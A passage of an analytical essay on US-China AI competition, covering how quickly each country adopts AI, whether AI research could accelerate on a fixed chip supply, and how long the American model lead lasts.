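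Finally, the Chinese government might not want to start automating its factories. Ball thinks China's leaders don't yet see AGI the way leading US AI companies do, and they might also be reluctant to hand control of factories to systems they didn't fully trust. A two-year delay would leave China with about three quarters of the automated industry it would otherwise have had if that industry doubled every five years, but only a sixteenth if it doubled every six months.

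## The view that adoption matters more than either lead

A country loses much of the benefit of having many factories or inventing AI models if it is slow to automate the factories or use the models. Some researchers think such delays matter more than who is ahead in either. They expect AI to spread as electricity and computers did, while people retrain, companies reorganise and governments rewrite rules. A six-month lead in models would then matter little, because few businesses could put a better model to use in six months. A larger stock of factories wouldn't multiply itself either, because people would have to automate the factories one by one.

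Suppose the leader gets a new kind of AI a year before its rival but needs 40 years to spread it through its whole economy, while the rival needs 20. If each country spreads it at a steady pace, the rival catches up two years after the leader began. By the tenth year, the AI is in use in 45 per cent of the rival's economy and 25 per cent of the leader's.

### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

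Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has turned this idea into a theory of great-power competition. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology than on whether it dominates the newest industries, which is a common explanation. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and depends on other innovations for much of its benefit. Electricity, for example, did much more for productivity once factories had reorganised around it and households had appliances to plug in.

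Most of this adapting happens inside ordinary companies, so a country needs many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. Ding calls the education and training that produces them "skill infrastructure". Examples include evening lectures at mechanics' institutes during the First Industrial Revolution and, later, university degrees in computer science. Once enough people have the skills, companies in many sectors adopt the technology, productivity rises across the economy, and the country outgrows its rivals. This can happen decades after the invention.

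Ding tests the theory on Japan in the 1980s and 1990s. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and in the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's. Japan should have kept gaining if leading the newest industries were enough, but it never caught up. The United States had a broader base of software engineers, and computers spread more widely through its economy. American productivity boomed in the 1990s, while computers changed Japan's services much less.

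There are other explanations for what happened to Japan. The Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne blame a lack of radical breakthroughs in computing. In a review included in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang says he thinks Japan had too few people to catch up and was unwilling to reform its economy. Ding replied that Japan's economy was large enough to pose a real challenge. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of the later gap came from computers and how much from the failure to reform.

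Kang's point about size also applies to China, which has four times as many people as the United States and can therefore match its GDP with a quarter of the output per person. Ding objects that power depends on efficiency as well as size, but size can still make up for slower adoption. If one country has twice as many factories as another, it could adopt AI in half the share of them and still have as many factories using it.

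Manufacturing still matters in this theory. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany was strong in the new chemical industry, but the United States grew faster. Ding credits this to American companies adapting machine tools, which are a manufacturing technology, to almost every branch of industry.

### Which country is better at adopting technology?

Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed to spread AI. In 2018, over 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate, and he expects cloud services to be an important way for AI to reach businesses. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States. According to a 2020 report he cites, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had started using data-based predictions to improve their operations. China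 also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States.

Some of the obstacles are political. China's internet controls make foreign cloud services harder to use, and its large state-owned companies hesitate to trust outside firms with their data. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding compares China to the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which was also much better at inventing technology than at spreading it.

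Much of this evidence is old, and some of it is out of date. Ding relied on reports from around 2020 for his claim that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt industrial robots. But SCSP says that in 2023 Chinese firms deployed as many industrial robots as the rest of the world combined. This doesn't prove that the typical Chinese factory automates quickly, because China has so many factories, but it is hard to call the country slow to adopt robots.

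Ding also cited a 2023 report that Chinese companies found language models expensive to adapt to their own work. Cheap models that companies can download and modify have probably reduced this problem, and Rhodium Group sees them as central to China's strategy of deploying AI widely.

Ding accepts that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very successfully. China might be fast when the government or a few large companies can drive adoption, and slow when millions of small businesses each have to work out how to use a technology. This may explain why Ding and the Stimson Center, which credits China with deploying new technology quickly, reach such different conclusions.

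### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect slow adoption, but their argument is about technology and society in general. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means that AI will follow much the same pattern as other powerful general-purpose technologies. They compare it to electricity and expect its transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

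Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* breaks their account into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using them, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each step has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models in ChatGPT nearly a year after OpenAI released the first ones. Use rose dramatically when the company made ChatGPT choose a model automatically. Institutions can be much slower than users. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

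Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that the essay also separates highly consequential tasks from less consequential ones. This makes sense because power station operators can't try out an unreliable system as casually as someone at home can try a chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI progress to continue, but they reject a sudden takeoff because they think many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They see progress as a back-and-forth between research and real-world use. An AI that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for people to try it, find its faults and change how they work.

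They argue that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress, and cite a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the next five years. They think his technical predictions were eerily accurate but his predictions about society mostly weren't, and say he has conceded this. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone could be right about how fast models improve and wrong about how fast they change the world.

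In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the newsletter writer oliviahelens objects that AI's gradual effects at first don't show that it will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies. This seems right, because slow adoption of AI that helps with parts of a job is weak evidence about AI that can do the whole job.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also seems stronger for the wider economy than for AI research. A software explosion could begin inside one AI company, without millions of other businesses changing how they work. Rhodium says that leading AI companies have already begun using their models to speed up work on the next ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, though, think outside bottlenecks limit the building of powerful AI as well as its use. If they are wrong about building it but right about using it, the leader could be far ahead in AI and still take years to turn that lead into greater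 production.

Slow adoption would also do less to prevent a sudden military advantage, since a cyberattack might need only one government agency to use the best AI. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said his analysis was mainly about long-run economic growth and was less relevant to other ways AI could affect national security.

### How much firms and factories use AI

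Estimates of AI use vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* compares several American surveys from 2025. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses, as reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

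| Survey | What it counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, November 2025 | American firms that used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks, weighted by employment | 11% | Mint |
| Hartley and colleagues, September 2025 | Americans who use generative AI at work | 37%, down from 46% in June | Mint |
| Bick and colleagues, August 2025 | Working-age American adults who use generative AI at work every day | 12.6%, up from 12.1% a year earlier | Mint |
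| NBER, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms that use any AI, according to their executives | 78% in the United States, 69% across the four countries | @IT |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Small businesses in its alumni network that use AI | 86%, with 15% having fully integrated it into core operations | The Tribune |
| Chinese state-affiliated figures, 2022 | Manufacturers with at least basic digital technology | 37%, with 4% at the leading edge | SCSP |

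The 11 per cent and 78 per cent figures could both be accurate. If a company's only use of AI is a manager drafting emails with a chatbot, the manager would probably tell the NBER that the company uses AI, but might not tell the Census Bureau that it uses AI to produce goods and services. Goldman's figure probably overstates use among small businesses in general, because owners who join a training programme may be unusually keen to try new things.

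Adoption has grown since the 2025 figures that worried investors. The share of Goldman's alumni using AI rose from 56 per cent in 2024 to 77 per cent in 2025 and 86 per cent in 2026. Klement's *High hopes* reports that the share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent in less than a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of individuals used generative AI in May 2026, at work or personally. Only about a quarter of those users did so every day.

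AI has had much less effect on companies than one might expect from the adoption rates. In the NBER survey, 89 per cent of firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and over 90 per cent reported no effect on employment. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28 per cent didn't use it at all. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which is far from explosive growth, though they may not be good at predicting what future models will do.

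These figures can't show whether American or Chinese factories use more AI. The American surveys cover businesses of all kinds, while the Chinese figures are from 2022 and measure digital technology more generally. China's government has set a target for AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027, but Rhodium calls it vague and difficult to quantify.

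### Could AI workers avoid the delay?

People who expect explosive growth can reply that AI able to do a whole job would be more like a skilled recruit than a new machine. Unlike electricity, a skilled recruit can fit into a company as it is, by learning its software, reading its files and asking colleagues for help.

If AI brought its own engineering skills and could help install more AI, Ding's skill shortage would matter much less. In the 2025 roundtable led by Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers so quickly that it drives its own spread. They leave the question open. If it does, America's larger pool of AI practitioners would be less of an advantage, and the number of AI workers each country could run would matter more.

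Companies that are slow to adopt AI might not delay its spread for long either. New companies staffed mostly by AI could take their customers, or the leading AI company could buy factories and run them itself, as Kokotajlo imagines. A few ambitious owners could then put AI to wide use without waiting for thousands of cautious managers to change their minds.

But recruits run into obstacles too. They need access to the company's systems and sometimes a professional licence, and somebody has to take responsibility for their mistakes. Extra engineers wouldn't modernise air traffic control if the difficulty was getting the institutions involved to agree. Companies also usually hire a few people at a time, whereas one that suddenly had 10,000 AI engineers would soon be short of something else, such as test equipment, parts or managers able to approve the engineers' plans.

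So far, most businesses use AI as a tool. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the owners who used AI in Goldman's survey relied on standalone chatbots, while only 18 per cent used agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. Among owners using AI, 84 per cent said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, 6 per cent had cut jobs because of it and 5 per cent had added some.

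This counts against the idea that businesses will use more capable AI as soon as they can buy it, though it doesn't refute the comparison with recruits, which is about AI that can do whole jobs. Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for these small businesses, since 73 per cent of those using AI spent less than $100 a month on it or nothing. But 77 per cent of all the owners surveyed said more training and resources would help, which fits Ding's emphasis on skills. A manager doesn't normally need a course to work with a competent new employee. If AI becomes more like one, businesses should need less of this help as models improve, and the gap between the 86 per cent that use AI and the 15 per cent that have fully integrated it should shrink quickly.

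## Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips

Nobody has seen whether AI research can keep speeding up on a fixed number of chips, because the number has never stopped growing. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock has doubled every seven months since 2022. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would happen with a fixed number of chips using data from a period when software, staff and chips all grew together. Their estimates are compatible with both a dramatic acceleration and no acceleration.

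### The feedback condition

Economists often write the pace of software progress like this:

g = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

- A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a given chip can do.
- g is the growth rate of A.
- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.
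- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.
- c is a constant that sets the scale.

Once AI does the research on fixed chips, research effort R grows in proportion to software efficiency A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. This ratio is the return to research, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

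In the earlier example of 1,000 AI researchers, the return is 1 if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, about 1.7 if it takes 1.5 times as much, and about 0.6 if it takes three times as much.

A return only slightly above 1 produces an explosion that accelerates very gradually. At a return of 1.2, with no duplicated work, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before, so efficiency has to rise 64-fold before progress is twice as fast. At a return of 2, it only has to rise fourfold.

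### Estimates of the return

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and gave a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a more detailed estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues have estimated the return for computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have estimated it for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli (2026) collects these figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds a new one. The last column below follows from the central estimate, assuming researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

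| Estimate | Software studied | Return | Range | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Tadepalli | Language models and vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
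| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes a return below 1.

This feedback alone is not enough to produce Davidson's forecast of three, and possibly ten, years of progress in a single year. If efficiency was tripling every year when staff and chips stopped growing, a return of 1.2 would fit only about 13 months of normal progress into the next year. Most of the speed has to come from the jump in research effort when a very large number of AI researchers first start work.

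The size of the explosion also depends on how far software can improve before it hits a limit. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors said the figures for this limit were especially speculative and came largely from asking people how far efficiency could go beyond the human brain's. He also granted that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the paper's simulations, which would make a really dramatic explosion more likely than the simulations suggest.

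### Why chips might set the limit

The feedback condition above assumes that twice as many AI researchers amount to twice as much research effort, even if they have no more chips for experiments, which usually involve training models. To include the chips, economists split research effort into chips for experiments, K, and thinking, L:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and the two halves give chips and thinking equal weight. Suppose K and L both start at 1, so R is also 1, and the company then gets unlimited AI labour but no more chips. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows and R approaches (½)^(1/ρ). When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort can at most double. When σ is 0.8, ρ is −¼ and the ceiling is 2⁴, or 16 times the starting level. When σ is 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting level,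 and when σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

| AI labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 8.3 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 16 times | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Whether the elasticity is 0.8 or 1 makes fairly little difference with ten times as much labour, but a huge difference with a thousand times as much. So it is hard to predict the effect of an enormous AI workforce from a period in which laboratories grew much less.

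A ceiling on research effort would eventually stop the acceleration, but a large burst of progress could come first. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year with a return of 1.2, and AI then raises research effort to its ceiling overnight. If the ceiling is 16 times the previous level, the company makes about three years of normal progress in the first year and about nine months' worth in the second. If the ceiling is twice the previous level, it makes about 14 months' worth in the first year and less than seven months' worth in the second. So Davidson's central forecast could come true even if chips were a serious bottleneck, but the million-fold gain in Kokotajlo's scenario could not.

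But the formula treats chips and thinking alike, so with an elasticity of 0.5, a team that started with a single computer could never more than double its output, however many chips it bought, which is hard to believe. The elasticity probably changes with scale, so even a good estimate for today's laboratories might not hold during a takeoff.

### What laboratories' past spending shows

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a blog post in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. Epoch noted that inputs often complement each other elsewhere in the economy, and thought this should count as evidence about AI research too.

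Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity, which is the percentage increase in chips per person for each 1 per cent increase in wages relative to the price of computing. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, combining headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and the computing used to train models. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years. If chips can easily replace researchers, the companies should have responded by using many more chips per person.

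The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers was 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. Allowing for the growing size of the best models reduced the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this economic model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

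The answers differ because the two versions count chips differently. The baseline version counts raw computing. Its price fell sharply, and the companies bought so much more that it took up a growing share of their spending, as one would expect if chips were replacing people. The other version counts experiments close to the size of the best current models. These models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. They probably wouldn't have done this if they could have hired more researchers instead.

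Which version is more realistic depends largely on how much a laboratory can learn from small experiments. Raw computing power probably matters more if the laboratory can test most ideas on models a thousandth of the size, but the number of large experiments matters more if many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. AI researchers who were much better at learning from small experiments could therefore get around the bottleneck, because they could in effect run many more experiments on the same chips.

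I would not put much weight on either number.

Whitfill and Wu treat both of their elasticity estimates with caution. They had no direct data on computing for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI put 90 per cent of its research and development computing that year into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs, which would make the ratio nine to one instead of one to three. If the true ratio was different but constant, the elasticity estimates wouldn't change. If it changed over time, both could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

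A laboratory could get much better evidence by randomly varying how much staff and computing power each team gets. As an easier alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Improvements that need bigger training runs

Laboratories also need chips to train the finished models. Researchers usually measure software progress as any improvement that extra computing doesn't explain, but some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, future methods of this kind might help much less.

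To study whether AI research can accelerate without more chips, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. If progress on fixed chips were limited to that remainder, the return to research would be about 0.1, and there would be no software explosion.

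This is a very pessimistic reading, because researchers could still find new methods that suit training runs of today's size. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that laboratories may have found so many methods that need large runs because they expected more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for methods that don't need large runs, though nobody knows how many they would have found.

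### More AI workers or more capable ones?

Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity because doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that each chip does on those tasks. In this model, a software explosion requires both to improve quickly.

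Suppose research needs every kind of task in a fixed proportion, and AI can do 90 per cent of them. Human researchers can concentrate on the other 10 per cent, so research can go at most ten times faster, however many AI workers there are. If AI can do 99 per cent, the maximum is 100 times. But if efficiency doesn't improve, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks, and research will speed up by far less than the maximum.

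Each condition has its own return, which has to be above 1:

- The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.
- The capability return depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. The resulting return is 3.45.

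Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which varied the inputs across the published estimates. He warns that this figure is not the probability of a software explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, so he thinks it would be most useful to measure how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

The capability estimate seems to leave a comfortable margin, but it assumes that AI research has the same mix of task lengths as the 96 tasks in METR's test, and research may include more long, messy tasks. More importantly, Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. It therefore shows that AI labour might be able to sustain an explosion if experiments weren't a bottleneck, but the dispute is about whether they are. The model could also be too pessimistic, because it leaves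 out the full automation of research and counts better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue only as an efficiency gain.

### How much does each better model help?

Cunningham and colleagues ask more directly how much each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next one. They multiply three numbers: the return to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips.

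One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It sets the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, that gain has to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

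The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

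The fourfold figure is probably too high, and researchers' time is only one of the inputs to research, so the effect on research effort may be well below 9 per cent. But the effect could have increased recently without showing in an average over 16 points. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the latest models would be adding 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

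An acceleration might also be temporary because AI improves only some parts of the research process. If a piece of code already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, AI can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, and notes that several observers think the agents have only been picking the low-hanging fruit.

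METR tested AI models on a project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and the models made only small contributions. This is some evidence that progress gets much harder for AI once the easy improvements are gone, though the test covered only one small model that people had already spent a lot of effort improving.

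Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to advance quickly in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier ones. A country could then have a huge lead in software for training AI without being much better at designing robots or running factories. That lead would be much less valuable in the contest between models and factories than a broad one.

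### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies have published more about their own research in 2026, but they have mostly measured how much they use AI and how productive their staff feel. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding tool. The figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also describes how staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to having agents write whole files. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart of how much the company's median researcher spends on AI each day.

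| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Productivity gain that technical workers reported | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic | Productivity gain that its own staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | How often its AI beat human researchers at making research decisions | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
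| OpenAI | Share of research computing that its internal coding AI uses | 100 times larger after six months, as of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on AI | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August |

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI has taken over. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the company's work on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 per cent of this work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and as Tadepalli notes, it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

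Anthropic nevertheless reports no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is consistent with Claude leading 26 per cent of the work. Even if that work took no staff time and staff moved to the remaining 74 per cent, they would finish everything only about 35 per cent faster. The eightfold increase in code is also consistent with this, because engineers can merge far more code without making eight times as many discoveries.

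OpenAI's figures show how quickly its researchers are coming to rely on AI, but they measure what the company puts into research and give little information about the results. They also make the shortage of chips look more serious. With a fixed supply, a chip running an AI researcher can't be used for an experiment, so a company would have to keep choosing between generating more ideas and testing those it already had.

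## How long a model lead lasts

American AI models are roughly half a year ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies usually match any given American model within months, so American companies stay ahead only by continuing to improve. If AI research accelerated, a half-year lead would be a bigger advantage, though perhaps only briefly.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model to take the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

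Most other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. The best open models mostly come from China and the best closed ones from the United States, so the gap between them roughly indicates the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI measured the open-closed gap across many abilities in May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives later results for hacking and furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking and related skills. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, tested a single Chinese model, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the most recent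 overall figure.

| Date in 2026 | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, across several abilities | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| May | Open and closed models, across many abilities | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| July | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| September | Open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
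| October | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Late in the year | The best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | About 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |

These figures mostly measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's, which can make the gap look easier to close than it is. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model in June that was only 3.4 months old. But it scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, while the newest American model scored 60. Similarly, Epoch's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, open models would take nearly seven months to close that 8-point gap, even if closed models stopped improving.

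The lag also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as four-month-old American models on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months old. UK AISI ran fewer of the long tests, considers them weaker evidence, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in tests of building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American lead. But The Decoder reports that the British and American institutes found it far behind on hacking, and thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 per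 cent, but that figure is little guide to the lead in months unless we know how quickly scores are rising.

The gap may have started to widen since then. According to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind, and the gap could grow to nine. American officials have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

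### Would the lag be the same in factories?

Epoch's furniture test is the closest of these to factory work. Models answer questions on 60 photos taken during the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind, much as in other areas.

But understanding a photo of a half-built table is much easier than building one. An AI running a factory would also have to control particular machines, notice when they were wearing out, and make very few mistakes. China's lag at this could be shorter, since its companies have far more production lines to learn from. Dean Ball thinks they might soon lead in robot software.

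The lag could also be longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that models trained on another model's outputs may do well on popular tests but worse on other work. If so, a Chinese model that looks six months behind on tests might be further behind in an unfamiliar factory.

### How a rival catches up

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding close behind the leader, who blocks the wind. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies in this way.

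That seems plausible given the difference in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. 80,000 Hours estimates that America has about 16 times as much as China, so one would expect China to be further behind than it is.

Just learning that something is possible can help a rival a lot. After OpenAI released o1, which reasons step by step before answering, several other companies built similar models within months, some using several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months.

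However, Epoch points out that even a company that immediately understood a new method might need three months to train a model with it, during which the leader would keep improving. Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to do most of the research despite copying.

Rivals can also train on the answers that the leader's models give. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, or chunks of text. About 4 billion were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning ability to other models.

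Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that this makes a company's computing go several times further, which helps a lot but probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Small copies also lose a lot of ability. On a difficult mathematics test, R1 scored 80 per cent, a copy of similar size 73 per cent, and a copy about 20 times smaller 29 per cent. Companies also still need their models to practise many skills by trial and error, which takes more computing.

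Chinese companies also build on one another's work. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that people in the field say DeepSeek gives away a strong base model and other companies close the rest of the gap with further training. American companies can learn from open models too, so this probably helps Chinese companies catch up more than it helps them overtake.

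Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, but they move in both directions. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. But 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more of them are staying there to work.

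Theft could close the gap much faster than any of this. A country that stole the leader's model weights would have an equally good model at once, though not the leader's chips or experienced staff.

Finally, a rival can buy a new robot or chip and take it apart. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers it unrealistic to stop other countries from getting any copies. A dismantled robot shows how the parts fit together, but it may not show how to make them cheaply or reliably, so taking one apart would most help a country with experienced manufacturers.

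### What lengthens a lead

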